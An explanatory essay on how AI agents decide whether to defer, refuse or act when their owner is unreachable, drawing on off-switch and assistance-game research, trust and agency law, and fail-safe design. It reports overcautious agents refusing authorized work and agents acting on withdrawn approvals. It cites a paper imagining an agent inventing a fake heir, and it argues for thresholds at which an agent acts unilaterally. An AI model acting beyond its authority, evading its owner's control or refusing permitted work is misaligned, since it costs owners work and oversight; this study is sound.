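In each round, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They try to maximise the expected sum of γᵗ*R* over all rounds *t*. The robot learns about θ by watching the human, and the human has a reason to teach it, because both get more reward when the robot knows more about θ. In the model, θ never changes.

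In one version, the human and robot first take turns, and then the robot acts alone and learns nothing more about θ. An agent whose principal has stopped answering is in the same position. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, once alone, the robot should act as if θ were the average of its belief.

In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then leaves a robot to make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose the human makes one of each, which the robot expects from anyone whose θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 1/2, and 90 of one kind would be worth 45 points on average. The robot therefore makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. But if θ is really 0.65, 90 paperclips would have been worth 58.5. Across the whole range, another choice would have been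 better two-thirds of the time, and making 50 of each loses an average of 3.3 points, which more computation can't prevent.

The human could have avoided most of it. Someone who considers just their own turn makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2, but in the best joint strategy, the human does so whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If θ is 0.49, the human scores 0.02 points less on their own turn, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. A principal who is about to leave should therefore choose examples based on what the agent will learn from them.

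Early studies of assistance games used environments with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one with about 10⁴⁰⁰, which is closer to the variety of things people ask for.

### What deferring is worth when nobody replies

A second model covers the choice between acting and deferring. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with an action in mind that would be worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative and the robot doesn't know it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off. The gain from waiting is

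Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's belief and π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth *U*. If the human allows exactly the actions that would help, Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm.

The human in this game always responds. To see how silence changes the decision, suppose a supplier offers the shop a discounted batch of stock until 5 a.m. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would want it, in which case buying it would be worth $100, and a 30% chance that the owner wouldn't, in which case buying it would lose $150. Buying without asking is worth 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $150 = $25 on average. If the owner is certain to answer, asking is worth 0.7 × $100 = $70 on average, because the owner will approve the purchase only if they want it.

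| Chance that the owner responds | Buy without asking | Ask, and don't buy if there is no reply | Ask, and buy if there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $70 | $70 |
| 0.8 | $25 | $56 | $61 |
| 0.4 | $25 | $28 | $43 |
| 0.2 | $25 | $14 | $34 |
| 0 | $25 | $0 | $25 |

Asking is worth $45 more than buying at once when the owner is sure to respond, and this advantage shrinks to nothing as the chance of a response falls to zero. If the agent treats silence as a refusal, asking is worse than buying at once when the chance of a response is below about 36%. The last column stays at or above $25 only because asking is free in this example and the offer stays open.

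Deferring helps only if the human's response depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a human presses the off switch at random, the robot never does better by waiting than by making its best choice alone. If acting is worth $25 on average, asking a half-asleep partner who approves 60% of requests without reading them is worth 0.6 × $25 = $15.

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain loses its reason to defer when its principal falls asleep. A designer who wants the agent to hold back while the principal sleeps has to give it a separate rule.

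Uncertainty isn't always enough even when the human does respond. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human makes mistakes, the robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, but doesn't prove that uncertainty is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making it as unsure as possible would make it less useful.

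### Evidence left in the room

An agent that can't reach its principal can still infer some of their wishes from its surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually arranged the places they use to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice sends a robot across a room to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

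Their algorithm considers what Alice might care about, simulates how she would have behaved in each case, and finds the preferences that make the present room most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(history | θ) over every history that ends in s₀

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it. The robot then weighs the inferred preferences against the instruction it was given.

An intact vase can be strong evidence that the person using the room cares about it. Suppose someone who doesn't care would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who cares would never break it. After 30 days of use, the chance that a careless person would have left it intact is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the robot began at even odds, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the person cares to 1 / (1 + 0.04), or about 96%. But if nobody has entered the room for those 30 days, the vase would be intact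 either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase. It also saw two apples in a basket near some trees and picked more, although nobody had told it to. In another test, it noticed that someone had used a battery to keep a toy train running, and fetched another. Robots programmed to avoid side effects wouldn't fetch the battery unless they were told to keep the train running.

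The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked through it. The robot avoided the vase again when it had no information about where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes passed close by.

The inference depends on the principal having shaped the environment. In a neglected environment, things survive because nobody has touched them. The old backups on the shop's server may exist because the owner wants them, or because a script makes one every night and nobody has ever cleaned up. In a shared environment, someone other than the principal may have shaped what the agent sees. A carefully labelled folder might reflect the habits of a technician who left in the spring. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, but their algorithm models only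 one person, Alice. A backup that the owner copied to a second disk last week is much better evidence of the owner's wishes than 300 files with automatic names.

Their tests also gave the robot a complete description of how its world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that description with learned models that reconstruct earlier actions. Its agent reproduced a simulated body's skill from a single snapshot of the body performing it perfectly. That evidence is very different from what an agent would find on a neglected server.

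### Planning for the worst

If the agent can't narrow its distribution, it can choose more cautiously. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that holds many models of the world, each predicting both events and rewards, so its uncertainty includes what is good. The agent considers only the most probable models, enough to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If a mentor, such as a human supervisor, seems likely to do much better, the agent may let the mentor choose the action.

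Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as its designers like, never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before. Designers don't have to list the events they are worried about. However, the results hold only if the agent's models include the true world and the mentor acts whenever the agent defers, and the calculations are too large to carry out in general.

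The words "sufficiently pessimistic" matter because a pessimistic agent can be more reckless than one that simply averages, if the disaster is less likely than its cut-off. Suppose the agent on the server has only two models, one in which the owner needs the backups (3%) and one in which the owner doesn't (97%). At a setting of 95%, the second model alone covers enough of the agent's belief, so the agent ignores the first and deletes the backups, even though deleting them loses $600 on average. At 99%, it considers both models and buys the storage.

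### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Another approach saves questions for situations where guessing is most dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that wants to avoid irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do. The agent never observes how high the stakes are, so it asks when a situation is unlike any in which the mentor has recommended the action it is considering. It also asks at random now and then.

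The paper first shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for advice less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But when advice carries over between similar situations and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

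In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well when some actions can't be undone. They explain why such an agent needs a mentor with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can't work out which is which by reasoning, and it can't try one and go back, but a mentor can tell it with one answer.

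Both guarantees assume that the mentor answers every question. Suppose an agent meets 20 unfamiliar situations a year, and each unaided guess has a 5% chance of causing irreparable harm. With a perfect mentor who always answers, the risk is zero. If the mentor leaves two of the 20 questions unanswered, the risk is 1 − 0.95², or about 10% a year. If the mentor never answers, the risk is 64%.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. In each round the agent either follows a policy that works in familiar situations or abstains, which always scores zero. Acting can score at most 1, but its possible losses have no limit. An agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. An agent that acts only in situations close to familiar ones, and abstains where it has evidence of harm, can eventually come close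 to the best possible average score. But if every situation is far from familiar, no method can safely find out where acting helps, and the agent has to abstain every time.

This result supports default-deny only when doing nothing is safe. On the night the disk fills, the agent has no harmless option, so it can't use the result to decide what to do.

### How well language models know one person

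All these methods start from the agent's beliefs about its principal, which an AI agent usually gets from a language model. Researchers test such beliefs by building "digital twins", models that use a person's earlier answers to predict new ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two large projects. In one, researchers interviewed 1,052 people, and the twins predicted their answers to a general social survey 86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. In the other, researchers collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, and the twins predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the human benchmark.

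*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the benchmark, in which researchers ask people the same questions again two weeks later and divide the model's accuracy by the people's own consistency. The figures from the second project imply that people repeated their answers about 82% of the time, so even a perfect record of someone's views from two weeks ago would miss nearly one answer in five.

A twin can score high accuracy without capturing what is particular to the individual, just as a predictor of patients' wishes can score well by following the majority. In their own tests, Wang, Hunt and colleagues found that twins could reproduce average human behaviour while revealing little about who differed from the average. The researchers point out that shuffling the twins' predictions among the participants would leave the averages unchanged. Newer models and more personal information helped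 in some respects, but not reliably. Assessors can check whether an agent predicts its owner's choices better than it predicts a stranger's. If it doesn't, it is describing people in general.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness when models predicted people's personality scores from their writing. Many predictions stayed close to the population average, which kept the average error low but did not show any knowledge of the individual. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing of the partial exceptions.

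### Asking before the principal leaves

The agent could have reduced its uncertainty about the owner's wishes by asking at 6 p.m., while the owner was still awake, "If the disk fills tonight, may I delete the old backups?" If there is a 95% chance of a yes, and the agent buys storage after a no, the expected cost of a full disk falls from $40 to $2. But at 6 p.m. the agent doesn't know whether the disk will fill. If the chance is one in ten, the question saves only $3.80 on average and takes up some of the owner's evening.

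*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for questions like this, with 20 simulated users who have 284 unstated preferences between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. An agent first helps a user with everyday tasks and may ask about anything. Then the user goes offline, and the agent must make decisions that depend on those preferences, such as whether to accept an invitation. Only its first relevant decision counts, because an offline user can't correct it. The table gives the range across eight language models.

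| What the agent had to work with | Correct decisions once the user was offline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 15.0–23.7% |
| Advice that it could ask about lasting preferences | 13.3–32.0% |
| An instruction to ask one such question per session | 18.2–32.1% |
| The relevant preference itself | 82.5–96.7% |

The agents could nearly always act on a preference once they knew it, but they rarely learned it. When they were only advised to ask, six of the eight models asked at most one question about preferences in seven sessions. When told to ask every time, seven of the eight did, but only 6 to 10% of their questions were about a preference that mattered later.

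The low scores partly reflect the study's design. Wu and colleagues kept only preferences that would surprise a helpful agent, and only test tasks that an uninformed agent got wrong in most trial runs. For more than a quarter of the preferences, none of the earlier tasks involved the relevant kind of action, so the agent had little reason to ask about them. The users and their preferences were also synthetic, and a real person might mention a dislike of crowds without being asked. The results still show that telling an agent to ask more isn't enough if it doesn't know what to ask about.

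Models often fail to ask even when they need the answer immediately. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did no better. Training on good questions raised the figure to over 88% on deliberately vague requests, without making the model question complete ones. That training rewarded questions that helped with the current request, so it is unclear whether it would also teach an agent to ask about future problems, such as a disk that isn't full yet.

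## When knowledge of the principal is out of date

Suppose the agent did ask the owner about the old backups in March, and the owner wrote, "If the disk ever fills, delete them." The disk fills in November. Deleting the backups could be a mistake even though the instruction covers this situation, because the agent is relying on a stale model, an estimate of the owner's wishes that was once accurate but may no longer be.

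The facts may have changed. For example, the technician may have moved the only copy of last year's orders into the backup folder in June. The owner's wishes may have changed. Perhaps they lost some family photos in August and now want to keep copies of everything. The owner's status may also have changed. If they sold the shop in October, the agent would have no right to act on their wishes, even if it knew them perfectly.

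### When the facts change

Trust law often deals with instructions that nobody can update. In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries on the settlor's terms. Those terms can last for decades, and by the time they cause trouble the settlor is often dead.

Under *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, a court may change the terms of a trust, or end it, if circumstances arise that the settlor didn't anticipate and doing so would further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the settlor's "probable intent" as far as practicable. Illinois has almost the same text in *760 ILCS 3/412*. In both states, a court may also change terms about how the trustee runs the trust, as opposed to who gets what, simply because they have become impracticable or wasteful. *Trust Modification or Termination for Unanticipated Circumstances* (Newman, 2012)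 compares these powers with older doctrines such as cy pres, which courts use mainly to redirect charitable gifts that can no longer serve their original purpose.

For example, a grandfather leaves money in trust for his granddaughter's university fees and forbids the trustee to spend it on anything else. After a car accident at 19, she can't study without a wheelchair and an adapted flat. He didn't foresee this, and paying for the flat would serve his purpose, so a court could allow it. If he had written "not even if she becomes disabled", he would have anticipated the circumstances, and the section wouldn't help her.

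An agent can reason in the same order. In March the owner wanted to free up space and thought the backups were worthless. The owner didn't foresee that the technician would put the orders there, and deleting the orders would defeat the purpose of the instruction.

A trustee who thinks the terms are out of date has to persuade a judge, though, and the agent has no judge at 2 a.m. Agency law fills half of this gap. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is a summary of American case law, like the Restatement of Contracts. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". This needs no court. New facts can therefore take away the agent's permission to delete the backups, but they don't give it permission to buy storage instead. (Emergencies have their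 own rules.)

### How long wishes last

Some of the best evidence on how long wishes last comes from end-of-life care, where doctors may have to rely on a form the patient signed years earlier. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed patients' preferences over time. Twenty-four had enough data to calculate how many preferences, or how many patients, stayed the same. In 17 of those 24, more than 70% of preferences were stable.

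Seriously ill patients changed their minds less than older adults without serious illnesses, and people who had done advance care planning changed less than those who hadn't. Preferences to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one. Nine studies of whether preferences changed along with health showed no consistent pattern. The studies differed so much in method and timing that the reviewers couldn't combine them into one overall rate.

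In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The reviewers recommend that doctors prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, and rely less on wishes recorded in advance.

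The two reviews' findings are closer than this suggests, because the reviews used different counting methods. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point in a study, so more interviews were bound to produce a higher count. Suppose each new interview has a 20% chance of producing a different answer from the one before. After one follow-up interview, 20% of patients would count as unstable. After six, 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, would.

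In the better studies, each extra interview was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their wishes, while longer follow-up made no detectable difference. This looks more like wishes fluctuating with health and mood than drifting steadily, though 15 studies are too few to be sure. If people's everyday wishes behave the same way, an agent predicting what its owner wants should consider several past answers together, because the most recent one may just reflect a bad day.

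### Whether an old wish binds a changed person

If the principal has changed their mind while still able to make the decision, the new wish replaces the old one. Philosophers disagree about people who have lost that ability. Their usual example is Margo, who has dementia and is always cheerful. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* considers what should happen if she gets pneumonia that antibiotics could cure, but she has refused life-prolonging treatment in an earlier directive.

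The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the directive should bind her doctors. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that we should respect even choices that seem bad for the person making them, because autonomy lets people shape their whole lives by their own values. That includes deciding how others will treat them after they become incompetent. He rejects the view that we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests best, which would make old directives weak, since people are poor judges of a condition they have never experienced. His objection is that we also let people act against what they believe to be their interests, as when someone refuses treatment so that others can have it.

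Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while competent, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone knew he would be appalled the next day. If he begs after an accident has deranged him, Dworkin would withhold it. The predicted regret is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Dworkin decides by whether the man was competent when he changed his mind.

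Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, gives more weight to the person who exists now. In *Advance Care Planning*, she warns that dementia directives may discriminate against the "later self". She gives three reasons to limit them: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are bad at predicting quality of life with dementia, and following the directive may harm the person living with dementia. On this view, Margo's happiness is a strong reason to give her the antibiotics.

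The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* accepts that the conflict between the two selves is a real problem but defends directives, because a person's life extends over time and looking only at its present quality leaves most of it out. The dispute partly depends on whether Margo is still the person who signed. Dworkin thinks she is, and admits that many of his arguments would fail if she weren't. Dresser's point about bad predictions holds either way, and it applies outside medicine too. An owner who has never had an outage may not know what they are choosing when they write "never wake me for anything under $1,000".

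A sleeping owner is an easier case. Dworkin says that someone who objects to a treatment and then falls asleep still objects to it. His test suggests that an agent should treat old prohibitions and old permissions differently. Under the Restatement, permission to delete the backups ends once the agent should realise that the owner would no longer agree. But if the owner wrote "never delete anything", then under Dworkin's test the agent would have to obey until the owner actually changed the instruction, even if the agent was confident that the owner would change their mind.

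### Death, incapacity and leaving the job

Under the Restatement, whether an agent's authority has ended depends mostly on what the agent has been told. Software isn't a legal agent, so these rules apply to it only by analogy.

| What happens to the principal | When the agent's authority ends |
|---|---|
| The principal revokes it | When the agent has notice |
| A person dies | When the agent has notice of the death |
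| A person loses capacity | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it, unless a written document keeps the authority alive |
| A company ceases to exist or starts winding up | At that point, unless the law provides otherwise |

An agent keeps its authority while its owner is under anaesthetic for an afternoon, because the owner's loss of capacity isn't permanent and no court has ruled on it.

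The older rule was harsher. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, decided in 1889, a New York court held an agent's act void because the principal had already died, although the agent didn't know. "There can be no agent where there is no principal," the court wrote. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* explains that under the previous Restatement, death still ended an agent's authority without notice, with some exceptions. The rule is logical, but it can leave suppliers unpaid because of a death nobody told them about.

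Some state statutes had already relaxed the rule. The Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* lets an agent with a durable power of attorney bind the principal's successors if the agent acts in good faith and without actual knowledge of the principal's death. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 35.501* protects agents of people serving abroad with the armed forces, whose deaths may go unreported for some time.

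A Michigan court held in *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004) that a principal's death doesn't revoke actions the agent has already completed. By analogy, a storage order that the agent placed before the owner died would stand, but if the agent had only drafted the order, it would lose the authority to place it on learning of the death. If the agent places the order anyway, the estate may still have to pay, because under the Restatement a supplier can rely on the agent's apparent authority for as long as it is reasonable to believe that the agent still has actual authority.

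A rule based on notice works badly for an agent that never receives notice. Some AI agents run on blockchains, hold their own money and pay for their own computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that nothing in such a system distinguishes "a wallet whose owner is dead from one whose owner is asleep". After an owner dies, the agent keeps trading, and nobody corrects it when it drifts from what the owner intended. The paper imagines a 2035 standard that requires every agent to have a human heir, who takes over once a registry records the owner's death. It also warns that under this standard thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and an agent could invent a fake human and name it as heir.

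Companies have a simpler version of the problem because they know when employees leave. Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" when its owner leaves the organisation or changes roles, and since March 2026 it has let administrators assign a new owner through its Power Platform software. Its identity system for agents requires each agent to have at least one sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. If a sponsor leaves, the role passes automatically to their manager. This guarantees that somebody is responsible, but the manager may never have heard of the agent, and the agent's memory still holds someone else's preferences.

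### How fast knowledge ages

A simple model shows how an agent's confidence should fall when it hears nothing new. If the true value of something moves by small, independent steps, the variance of the agent's estimate after *t* weeks is

σ²(t) = σ₀² + q × t

where σ₀² is the variance at the start and *q* is the drift rate, the variance that each week adds.

Suppose the agent estimates that its owner would let it spend up to $200, with a standard deviation of $20, and that this limit drifts with a variance of 100 per week. A $160 purchase is $40 below the estimate, which today is two standard deviations, so if the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the purchase is within the limit is 97.7%. After nine weeks, the variance is 400 + 900 = 1,300 and the standard deviation is about $36. The $40 margin is then 1.11 standard deviations, and the chance falls to 86.6%.

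| Weeks since the last information | Standard deviation | Chance that $160 is within the limit | Largest purchase with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | 97.7% | $167 |
| 2 | $24 | 94.9% | $160 |
| 9 | $36 | 86.6% | $141 |
| 26 | $55 | 76.7% | $110 |
| 52 | $75 | 70.3% | $77 |

If the agent has to be 95% sure that a $160 purchase is within the limit, the standard deviation can't exceed $40 / 1.645, or $24.32. It reaches that level after (24.32² − 400) / 100 ≈ 1.9 weeks. A $120 purchase would meet the same requirement for nearly 20 weeks. Even if the agent knew today that the limit was exactly $200, it could justify a $160 purchase for only about six weeks.

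The drift rate is the weak point. The agent could estimate it by comparing the owner's answers to the same question at different times, but some of the difference will be noise. People in the digital-twin research repeated only about 82% of their answers after two weeks, and few of them can have changed their views that fast. An agent that mistakes noise for drift will ask too often. If the owner's wishes fluctuate around a settled level, the variance will also eventually stop growing.

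The model also leaves out sudden changes. An owner who loses their biggest customer may cut the limit to $50 in an afternoon. If an event like that has a 1% chance of happening each week, the chance that it has happened within nine weeks is 8.6%, and an estimate based on gradual drift would not account for it.

### Agents that use old memories

AI agents often rely on outdated information even when they have something newer. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg. The researchers asked each system whether the old information still held, and gave it both a request that assumed it did and a neutral one, such as for a commuting plan.

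The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time if the request assumed the old fact. When the new remark concerned something else, like the broken leg, it objected 14% of the time. Agents may also fail to notice when instructions given in advance are out of date, since those instructions also assume that the facts haven't changed.

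The systems had more trouble using newer information than finding it. When researchers asked one memory system about an old fact, or asked a question that assumed it, a search found the newer remark 77.5% of the time. But when the newer remark first arrived and the system retrieved the old one alongside it, the system marked the old one for updating only 3.3% of the time. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap. In its hardest tasks, agents could see the latest value in 55 episodes and acted on it in 30.

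### Agents that use old approvals

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models tasks such as updating a record, and told them to make a change only while it was still approved and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how often each model made the change anyway.

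| Model | No signal | Could check the status | Received a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some tasks.) The three strongest models almost always stopped when someone notified them. Without a notice, the agents sometimes had no way to know about the change, but often they could have found out by rereading the record and didn't. GPT did well with the status tool because it checked the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet. So when someone sends it, the kind of notice the Restatement relies on works for software too.

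Santos-Grueiro also found five published security flaws in which an approval stayed in effect after the thing approved had changed. In one, a user approved a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten it.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to give each permission an expiry date. In the spending example, an agent that must be 95% sure has to ask the owner about 27 times to keep making $160 purchases all year, assuming each answer restores its original certainty. For $120 purchases, it has to ask about three times. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who get too many such requests tire of them and grant broad permissions, such as "remember my approval", which leaves them worse off than before. A permission can also expire when the owner can't be reached, such as on the second day of the owner's trek.

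Designers can instead tie the expiry to the work. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that gets access to an extra file for one step and loses it when that step is finished. This requires nothing extra from the user, but it suits jobs with clear steps better than a job like "keep the shop running".

Rechecking just before acting takes little time if a computer can do it. In Santos-Grueiro's system it added less than a millisecond on average. The check has to be part of the action itself, because an owner can withdraw approval between a separate check and the action. Strict checks also produce false alarms. When an approval covered one exact version of a record, a harmless edit to an unrelated field voided it. And if two approved changes to the same record arrived together, making the first voided the approval for the second. An agent can recheck facts and permissions this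 way, but not the wishes of someone it can't reach.

A trigger voids an instruction when a particular event happens, so the agent's software needs a record of what each instruction depends on. *PACMI* (2026) links memories to one another, so when the agent learns that a user has moved from Sydney to San Francisco, it also stops recommending Sydney restaurants but keeps the old address as history. Chao and colleagues built a system that compares each new remark with older memories as soon as it arrives. The system raised a small model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the model still adapted to the change in under half of the neutral requests.

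Permissions need similar records. *ResidualAuth* (2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before the company withdraws its manager's authority. Whether the export may go ahead depends on whether anyone else had independently authorised it, which a list of the agent's current permissions can't show.

The owner could have combined these remedies in March: "Until 31 December, if the disk fills and nobody has changed the backup folder since today, you may delete the backups. This ends if I sell the shop." At 2 a.m. in November, the agent can check the date and the folder without waking anyone, and it will find the technician's change from June. But it won't find out that the owner has sold the shop unless someone tells it.

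## Whether to refuse, hold or act when time runs out

By 4:50 a.m. the agent moving the online shop may have run out of people to ask and things to check. It has an estimate of what the owner wants, and the disk will be full in ten minutes. It can refuse to do anything unauthorized and let the shop go down. It can hold by pausing the image uploads until the owner wakes at 7. Or it can act by buying storage or deleting the old backups.

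### Why computers refuse by default

Default-deny comes from computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published a list of principles for protecting information in shared computers. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reprints the list for a university course. Under one principle, "fail-safe defaults", the system denies all access unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965.

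Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument is that a mistake in the rules is easier to notice when it blocks access than when it allows it. Suppose a company lists the people who may open its payroll file and leaves out an accountant. On payday the accountant can't open the file and complains, and somebody corrects the list within the hour. If the company instead lists the people who may not open the file and leaves out a warehouse clerk, the clerk can read everyone's salary. Nobody may ever find out, because the system seems to work normally. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the designers of a large system will always overlook something, and that anything they overlook is safer closed to everyone.

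This applies well to AI agents, which can do far more things than anyone could list. But the argument depends on somebody being there to notice a wrong refusal. The accountant complains on payday, but the owner is asleep and doesn't learn of the agent's refusal until 7. The mistake is still easy to detect then, but the shop has already been down for two hours, at a cost of $600.

Wrong refusals can also be very common. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven language models 24 tasks that a user had explicitly authorized, and 120 in which the agent lacked approval or something else it needed. Without special instructions, GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 authorized actions and held back in 64 of the 120 other cases. With written instructions on when to pause, it held back in 100 of the 120, but carried out only one of the 24 authorized actions. Three of the other models improved on both counts.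 A user at the keyboard would soon notice an agent refusing approved actions, but if the user is away, the agent could waste a whole night.

### The cost of doing nothing

An agent that refuses in effect chooses a $600 outage over a $40 purchase. The owner would probably replace a human night manager who did the same because nobody had mentioned storage.

The best-guess rule at least lets the agent use what it knows. Suppose the agent faces 100 nights like this one. On 95 of them the owner would want the storage, and on the other five an outage would cost nothing. Always refusing would cost $57,000 in total, and always buying $4,000.

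But the rule still ignores the size of the possible losses, so the same agent might delete the backups.

### A safe state for each machine

Engineers choose a safe state for each machine to enter if it loses power or contact with its operator. Most trains brake automatically if the pressure in the brake pipe drops, because a stationary train is usually safe. A drone that shut off its motors in flight would fall, so many consumer drones fly back to where they took off if they lose their radio link. Pilots can often choose hovering or landing instead. The right choice depends on the flight. For example, a drone that took off from a moving boat might fly back to its launch point and land in the sea.

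One device can need two defaults. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which opens only from the inside. Wrongly keeping someone out only makes them walk round to the main entrance, but wrongly keeping someone in during an emergency could kill them. The alarm alerts staff when someone uses the door.

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a default for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft, such as armed drones. These weapons attack only targets that a human operator has selected. If one lost communications, it was not to select and attack new targets. The rule didn't stop it from attacking a target the operator had already selected, so losing contact didn't cancel the operator's earlier authorization.

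The next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that rule but has a more general one, most of which was in the 2012 text. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't get more input, so it would have to end the attack.

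Dropping the old rule may have changed little in practice. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the new version requires a review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. A drone that started choosing its own targets when it lost its link would have such a mode, so senior officials would normally have to approve it. The 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons outside its limits. Still, designers lost a plain statement that an armed drone must not start choosing its own targets when the link fails.

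Even this directive doesn't treat inaction as the ideal. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and rules out reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The 2023 text may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed revision could cut testing or weaken operators' ability to use their own judgment.

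### How sure the agent has to be

An agent that may use its own judgment can compare what it would gain by acting with what it could lose. Let *p* be the probability that the principal would approve of an action. Let *B* be the net gain if the action is welcome, and *C* the net loss if it isn't, both compared with not acting. On average, acting gains

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero when p × (B + C) is greater than C, so the agent should act if *p* is above

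p* = C / (B + C)

This is the approval threshold, the lowest probability of the principal's approval at which acting has a better expected result than not acting.

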